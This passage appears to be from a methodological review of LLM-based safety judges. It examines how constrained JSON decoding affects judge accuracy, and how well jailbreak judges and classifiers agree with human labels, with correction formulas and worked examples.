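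The mask also makes the wrong label more likely. In the example, the probability of "harmless" rises from 0.21 to 0.33. Out of 100 such responses, the unmasked judge would give 42 right verdicts, 21 wrong ones and 37 that the program can't read. The masked judge would give 67 right and 33 wrong. Nguyen and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, so by their measure the mask is a clear improvement. An evaluator who would have a person label the 37 unreadable cases might prefer the unmasked judge.

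The theorem also doesn't show that JSON is as good as free text, because it compares two runs with the same prompt. It doesn't fully cover a schema with an explanation field either, where the mask applies while the judge is reasoning and can change that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues say accuracy could then rise or fall.

### The matched experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included school mathematics and Last Letter, the puzzle from the 2024 dispute. The models either reasoned inside a JSON field, reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, or reasoned freely and left a second model to extract the answer. On these two tasks, turning on the mask never lowered a model's average accuracy.

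Some of the gains are very large because the unmasked scores depend on a very strict parser. When Gemma 2 9B reasoned inside JSON, masking raised its score on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had parsed. The parser rejected JSON inside a code fence or after ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that the prompt didn't ask for those formats, but many evaluation programs routinely remove code fences and would probably have shown a much smaller gain.

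The study also separates rules about format from rules that exclude impossible answers. In Last Letter, an answer must have exactly four letters. After reasoning freely, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON format. Adding the four-letter rule raised its score by 17.4 percentage points to 71.0%, the largest gain from excluding invalid answers.

Part of that gain comes from tidier formatting, such as turning "H E N E" into "HENE". The rule also corrected real errors. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule made it add the missing letter. A safety schema with two allowed labels already excludes every invalid answer, so an evaluator has no comparable rule to add.

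Some models still scored poorly when they reasoned inside JSON. With the full mask, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. In 2024, however, Kurt got 77.3% from the same model on this puzzle with an enforced structure and a different prompt, so a low score with one JSON prompt is poor evidence about JSON in general.

In the experiment closest to safety judging, four models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues then kept the prompt but changed the mask to allow only substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

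An evaluator could easily make a similar mistake. If the prompt asks for "harmful" or "not_harmful" but the schema allows only "unsafe" or "safe", the mask blocks the label the judge was about to write, and the judge may not always choose the equivalent one instead. Using exactly the same labels in the prompt and the schema avoids the problem.

### When the schema leaves out the right output

The theorem's condition can also fail if the right output is "cannot judge". Zhao and colleagues' main judge prompt allows only "yes", if the response provides harmful assistance, or "no", if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. It has no instruction for an empty or corrupted response. The judge would probably answer "no", which counts as safe.

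*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) gives its judges two more options, one for responses showing that the tested model misunderstood the request and another, "INDETERMINATE", for empty or corrupt text and strings of symbols.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are corrupt, and a judge with an "indeterminate" label uses it correctly on 40 of them. If the evaluator enforces a schema with only "safe" and "unsafe", the judge can no longer give those 40 correct outputs. Enforcing the schema might also repair 20 malformed verdicts on the other 950 responses, 18 of them correctly. The evaluator would then have 22 fewer correct outputs, even though every output would be readable.

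"INDETERMINATE" describes a problem with the tested response, so it gives a judge no clear way to decline the task. Whether the theorem applies to a judge that would otherwise refuse depends on which output the evaluator counts as right. If every response must be labeled safe or unsafe, the right label is always allowed and the mask makes it more likely. If the right output is a statement that the judge won't assess the response, a two-label schema reduces the probability of that output to zero.

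### The case against the mask

Reddy and colleagues (March 2026) start from the same formula but reach the opposite conclusion. They measure how far the mask moves a model's output distribution from its unmasked one. Each step adds log(1/α), which is about 0.1 when α is 0.9 and 2.3 when α is 0.1. If a model would most likely begin with "The answer is" but the mask forces it to write a brace, it then continues from text it was unlikely to produce, and they argue that this makes its answer worse.

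This could well happen, but the measure doesn't show whether the model has moved towards a right or wrong answer. In the "harmful" example, the two steps add up to 0.46, and the right label becomes more likely.

Their most direct evidence comes from competition mathematics. The table below combines two sets of their results. "Any format" counts all correct answers, and "valid only" counts only those in valid JSON.

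| Model | Plain prompt, any format | JSON requested, any format | JSON requested, valid only | Mask, valid only | Draft then mask, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
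| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Reddy and colleagues compare the "any format" columns with the masked column. By that comparison, asking for JSON lowers accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowers it by another 9 to 28. But the masked scores match those they report elsewhere under the stricter rule. If the stricter rule applies to both sides, accuracy is almost the same with the mask as without it, and slightly higher on average.

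The same mask can appear harmful or helpful depending on how answers are scored. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 items in plain text, all correctly, and 40 in JSON, half of them correctly. With a mask, it answers all 100 in JSON and gets half right. Its score falls from 80% to 50% if correct answers count in any format, but rises from 20% to 50% if only valid JSON counts.

The three studies made different choices about this:

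| Study | Right answer in the wrong format, without a mask | Measured effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Counts as right | Average loss of 1.6 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Counts as wrong | No loss, and gains of up to 86.7 points |
| Reddy and colleagues | Counts as right when measuring the mask's cost | Loss of 9 to 28 points on mathematics |

Scoring doesn't explain everything, because Lee and colleagues also accepted right answers in any format and found a much smaller loss from the mask. In a separate run by Reddy and colleagues, 91% to 98% of the masked outputs from four of the models were valid JSON, so invalid JSON can't account for most of the gap either. Reddy and colleagues used older models and a schema with a list of steps, which may have made the task harder. Their scoring program may also have missed some right answers inside the JSON, as the first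 one in *The Format Tax* did.

For a safety evaluator, the right comparison depends on the pipeline. If a second model can read verdicts in any format, the "any format" score applies, and a mask could reduce accuracy. If the program accepts only valid JSON, the mask can help much more.

Reddy and colleagues also found that a tighter schema can reduce accuracy. Requiring an integer instead of text in the answer field lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's school mathematics score from 49.4% to 45.9%. This seems to contradict the gains that Nguyen and colleagues got from excluding invalid answers. One possible reason is that the standard prompt specified a text answer. If the prompt stayed the same, the schema blocked the form the model had been told to use, much as in the film-review test with substitute words.

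### How much the schema asks for

*Capacity, Not Format*, from June 2026, helps explain why a format request hurts some models and not others, though it did not test token-by-token masks. It compared three prompts on 100 hard mathematics problems. One was short and free-form, one used a long JSON schema, and one asked for roughly the same information as the schema but in ordinary prose.

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Same information in prose | Long JSON schema |
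|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra information lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points for Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and putting that information in JSON lowered it by another 19 to 28. This fits the paper's explanation that only models with little spare capacity lose accuracy.

Truncation caused most of Haiku's loss. Nearly half of its JSON outputs reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 lifted its score to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and its score hardly changed with a higher one, so truncation can't explain its loss.

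The size of the schema also mattered. With only a reasoning field and an answer, Haiku and GPT-4o mini did about as well as in free text. This fits *The Format Tax*, where Haiku lost no accuracy with a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens. A judge that returns an explanation and a label has a similarly small schema. Evaluators have more reason to test a judge against free text if it must restate the request, score a dozen criteria and check its own work, because its schema is closer to the long one.

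Forced function calling was even worse: GPT-4o mini's score fell from 60% in free text to 10%, and its output was less than half as long. The test used an old model on hard mathematics, but the result is a reason to be careful with forced calls when a verdict needs several steps of reasoning.

It is less certain that stronger models are unaffected by output format. With the long schema, Sonnet scored 93% in the original run but only 60% and 63% in two later runs, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. The paper attributes the drop to a change in the provider's system, but the format may also have caused it. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

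*Capacity, Not Format* also cites *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These results can be consistent with large losses elsewhere if format matters mainly when a task is hard for the model. *Capacity, Not Format* likewise found no significant effect on school mathematics, which was easy for all four of its main models.

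Its results on law may be more relevant to safety judging, since both involve applying rules to a case. JSON raised Haiku's score by 15 points on law questions and lowered it by 13 on physics. The paper suggests that the schema helped on law by making the model go through the options one at a time. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the law result is only weak evidence that a schema built around a judge's criteria could help.

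### Reasoning first and formatting second

These studies disagree about how the decoder's mask affects accuracy, but each found that models usually do better when they reason freely before producing the required format. In *The Format Tax*, answering in free text and reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11, though its average gains were larger.

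*Capacity, Not Format* got a similar result in one call, using a prompt that separated solving from formatting. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%.

The second step may change the answer as well as its format. In *The Format Tax*, some two-call scores were several points higher than the free-form scores, possibly because the model saw the question again and could correct its answer. A safety judge that sees the tested response again could likewise change its verdict, which is another reason to leave that response out of the conversion step.

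Draft-conditioned decoding can also lose a right answer. Four small models using it kept a correct mathematics answer in 73% to 84% of cases and corrected a wrong one in at most 3.3%. Copying "unsafe" from the draft should be much easier than copying a mathematical expression, and an evaluator can check this by comparing a sample of free-text verdicts with the final labels.

The extra call roughly doubles the number of tokens, according to *The Format Tax*. It may help very little for a capable hosted judge with a short schema, but it is more worthwhile for a small open judge, a long set of criteria or responses that require careful reading.

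### The missing test on harmfulness labels

A search found no such comparison on harmfulness labels. Biskupski and Kleber used JSON for all their accuracy tests, so their results can't show whether the judges would have been more accurate in free text.

An evaluator could run the comparison on responses that people have labelled. The judge would assess each response in free text, in JSON without a mask, in JSON with the same prompt and a mask, and in free text followed by a masked conversion. A second model or a person would read the free-text verdicts. The evaluator would count unread cases separately from wrong ones and, as in the field-order example, false positives separately from false negatives.

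The number of labelled responses needed depends on the size of the effect. If two conditions disagree on 10% of responses, about 300 would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy, but detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,000. The film-review result suggests that the mask's effect on a simple label could be smaller than either. A large part of the sample should therefore be responses that are long, ambiguous or likely to make the judge refuse, with their results reported separately.

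## Readable but wrong: safety judges checked against human labels

In *The Format Tax*, requesting and enforcing a format lowered the open models' accuracy by about six percentage points on average. Safety judges' verdicts can differ from human labels by far more than that, even when the program can parse every verdict.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a trained classifier and three prompted judges on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The classifier was HarmBench's Llama 2 13B model, which was trained to recognise harmful responses. The prompted judges were small open chat models asked to answer "Yes" if a response was harmful and "No" otherwise.

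| Model | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate from its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 45% |

The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures, which imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful. The classifier missed about 7 of these and wrongly flagged about 52 harmless responses. Qwen2.5 3B flagged only about 18 responses. It was usually right when it answered "Yes", but it missed about 254 harmful responses.

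### How the audit counted refusals

Some of those misses could be judge refusals that the program recorded as "No". Gao took the label from the judge's first token, but the paper gives no rule for a first token that is neither "Yes" nor "No". The three prompted judges' recall figures all fit the same total of 270 harmful responses, so Gao probably didn't drop refusals from the calculation. A count of the first tokens would show whether the judges refused at all and, if so, how many of the "No" labels were refusals.

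The prompt may also have lowered recall. It defined harm in a single sentence, and Gao did not tune it. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, Qwen2.5 7B had more detailed instructions and did better on average than every specialised classifier. Its recall of 0.174 in Gao's test comes from one model with one prompt, and a different prompt might raise it a lot.

### Two complete sets of verdicts

Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and an evaluator can use either of two judges. Both have a precision of 0.9.

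| Judge's recall | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 195 | about 22 | 21.7% |
| 0.06 | 18 | 2 | 2.0% |

Every verdict parses in both cases, so the bounds for unread cases have zero width and don't show whether the verdicts are correct. With the second judge, the tested model would seem to resist almost every attack, although its true rate is 30%.

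Checking the flagged responses by hand wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 18 of the second judge's 20 flags are correct. The evaluator has to read some of the responses labelled safe. Of the 980 that this judge labelled safe, 282 are harmful, so a random sample of 20 would contain about six harmful ones.

Gao recommends the same precision correction as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, but not as a remedy for low recall. The correction would lower the second judge's rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

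### Correcting for both kinds of error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a 1978 formula for imperfect screening tests. It rearranges the relation that Chouldechova and colleagues gave between the true and reported rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The first judge flags about 22 of the 700 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 3.1%. Its corrected rate is (0.217 − 0.031) / (0.65 − 0.031), or 30%. The second judge's corrected rate is also 30%, because the example gives that judge's exact error rates.

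In practice, the evaluator has to estimate recall from responses that people have labelled harmful, and the false positive rate from those they have labelled harmless. With 100 of each, the first judge might by chance catch 60 or 70 harmful responses instead of 65, which would change its corrected rate to 33% or 28%. The second might catch 4 or 8 instead of 6, which would change its corrected rate to 46% or 22%.

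Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. With 1,000 judged responses and those 200 labels, it is about 7 percentage points either way for the first judge and 32 for the second. If people instead labelled a random 200 of the 1,000 responses and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points, so correcting even the first judge's results is no better than not using it. With a judge that had a recall of 0.95 and the same false positive rate, the margin would be about 4 points.

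The paper's example needs about 200 labelled responses to get an interval less than ten points wide in total. This is an easy case because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. A rate nearer 50% would need more labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking recall minus the false positive rate before trusting any correction. This difference is the denominator of the correction formula, so a small value greatly magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. It is 0.62 for the first judge and 0.06 for the second.

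It is also risky to correct one model's results with judge error rates measured on another model. Suppose models A and B both have a true rate of 30%, and the judge has a false positive rate of 3% on each, but its recall is 0.65 on A's responses and 0.45 on B's. The reported rates are 21.6% and 15.6%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 30% and 20%, which widens a false gap of 6 points to about 10. Fiedler found a worse result with biology exam questions, where a shared correction gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

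Large error rates also occur in current safety benchmarks. The group of evaluators in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to every system, a model that gave hazardous responses 10% of the time would have a reported rate of 42%, and one that did so 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 47%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating the absolute rates as precise and grades systems against a fixed reference instead. This works best if the evaluators make similar errors on every system.

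### Judges under changed conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a test in which four models built for safety judging did little better than guessing. One was the HarmBench classifier that Gao also tested. The researchers collected responses from four open models under several attacks and compared the judges' labels with human labels.

The study has 6,642 human labels, the total given in the abstract. The researchers provided 2,370 and hired labellers provided 4,272. The total also appears once in the paper as 6,442, which is presumably a typo.

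On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and reached 58% for Gemma 27B. In Gao's audit, the same classifier was 90% accurate.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so few obvious refusals were left. They agreed that the response was harmful in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives this share as 78%, apparently because it swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

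A judge can have high overall accuracy but do poorly on hard cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, which the judge always labels correctly, and it labels 55% of the other 200 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 91%. "Coin flip" therefore fairly describes these judges on difficult responses, but not on a typical set. The difficult responses still matter a great deal for the attack success rate. If half of the 200 are harmful, the judge makes 90 errors in a set with only 100 harmful responses.

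Accuracy also varied with the attack, the tested model and the type of harm, so a judge validated on one set of responses may do much worse on another. Adding more judges didn't solve this. On several harmful requests, nearly all the judges agreed, and they were usually wrong.

*Judge Reliability Harness*, which presents a tool for testing judges, also found that no judge was reliable in every setting, based on preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks. Changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors. People can also write responses to fool a judge, and error rates measured on ordinary responses may not apply to these.

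### A one-word judge that matched 98.6% of human labels

A judge that returns a single word can still be very accurate. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 label responses SAFE or HARMFUL without any explanation, and allowed up to three attempts per response. One of the authors reviewed 624 responses without seeing the judge's labels and found 366 of them harmful. The researchers compared three sets of judging instructions:

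| Instructions | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older StrongREJECT instructions | 90.5% | 29 | 30 | 58.5% |
| Earlier SAFE/HARMFUL version | 96.0% | 24 | 1 | 62.3% |
| Final SAFE/HARMFUL version | 98.6% | 6 | 3 | 59.1% |
| Human labels | | | | 58.7% |

The least accurate instructions gave the rate of harmful responses closest to the human rate, because their 29 false positives and 30 false negatives almost cancelled out. These errors would not cancel out with a safer model. If only 5% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the older instructions would give a rate of about 15% and the final version about 7%. Matching the human rate on one set of responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

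Gao's prompted judges also gave one-word answers, so the output format alone can't explain their low recall. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much larger model and had more detailed instructions. Under these instructions, partial help counted as harmful if someone could use it, even with a disclaimer, while merely repeating the request counted as safe. The instructions also stated that the judge was only classifying existing text, which may have prevented some refusals.

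The 98.6% figure may be too optimistic for other evaluations. All 624 responses came from two kinds of attack, and the instructions included special rules for one of them. The researchers also compared the three versions on the same responses, so the best version's score may be partly luck. A fresh set of labelled responses would give a fairer estimate.

### Scales, binary labels and stated criteria

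*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the type of verdict matters. GPT-4o judged the same 1,040 responses with each of four judge prompts from earlier papers. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses harmful.

| Verdict | Criteria for harm stated? | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate |
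|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | No | 16 | 16 | 4.6% |
| Binary label | No | 10 | 12 | 4.8% |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | Yes | 7 | 24 | 6.3% |
| Binary label | Yes | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

The binary prompt with stated criteria made the fewest errors. Of the two scale prompts, the one with criteria missed fewer harmful responses but flagged more harmless ones, so both made almost the same number of errors. The 1-to-5 prompt flagged 4.6% of responses, the same share that humans labeled harmful, but a third of its flags were wrong.

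These comparisons are only suggestive because the prompts differed in other ways, there were few harmful responses, and one person provided all the human labels.

A scale also needs a cutoff. Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale as harmful, which gave a harmful rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some studies do, lowered the rate to 1.3%. The cutoff had little effect on the 0-to-10 scale because most scores were close to one end or the other.

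Evaluators can also disagree because they use different definitions of harm. In one of the study's examples, a request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates. Two safety tools flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o given stated criteria treated it as parody. Many studies leave the definition of harm to the tool. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own.

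The choice of safety judge can change which model looks safer. Human labels gave similar attack success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3, at 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3 refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed misinformation from Llama 3.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger disagreement between scoring methods over attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The average success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a prompted judge that considered how specific and convincing the answer was. The study had no human labels to measure each method's accuracy, but the researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the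 request back into English, so the 96.0% is clearly much too high.

### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

Gao recommends using a trained classifier rather than a prompted judge, but a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the responses it judges. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses in Gao's audit, which used the set built to validate that classifier, but only 27 of the 48 in Wan and colleagues' study. It also wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses in *JailbreakBench* (2024).

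A prompted judge can do better with a good procedure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with five prompted methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. All five methods used the same open model, an "uncensored" version of Qwen chosen to reduce judge refusals, so differences in their results came mainly from how they reached a verdict.

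| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy on 400 responses | Accuracy on 330 non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Trained to recognise the requested behaviour | 88.3% | not listed here |
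| JailbreakBench's prompt | Gives one overall verdict | not listed here | 85.5% |

Only 73 of the 330 non-refusals were successful attacks, so labelling every response a failed attack would have been right 78% of the time. This makes the 85.5% accuracy of JailbreakBench's prompt less impressive. About a third of the responses it flagged were not successful attacks.

JADES may have had an advantage on the 400 responses, because its developers also created that dataset. It also had the highest accuracy on the other set, which came from the developers of a competing method.
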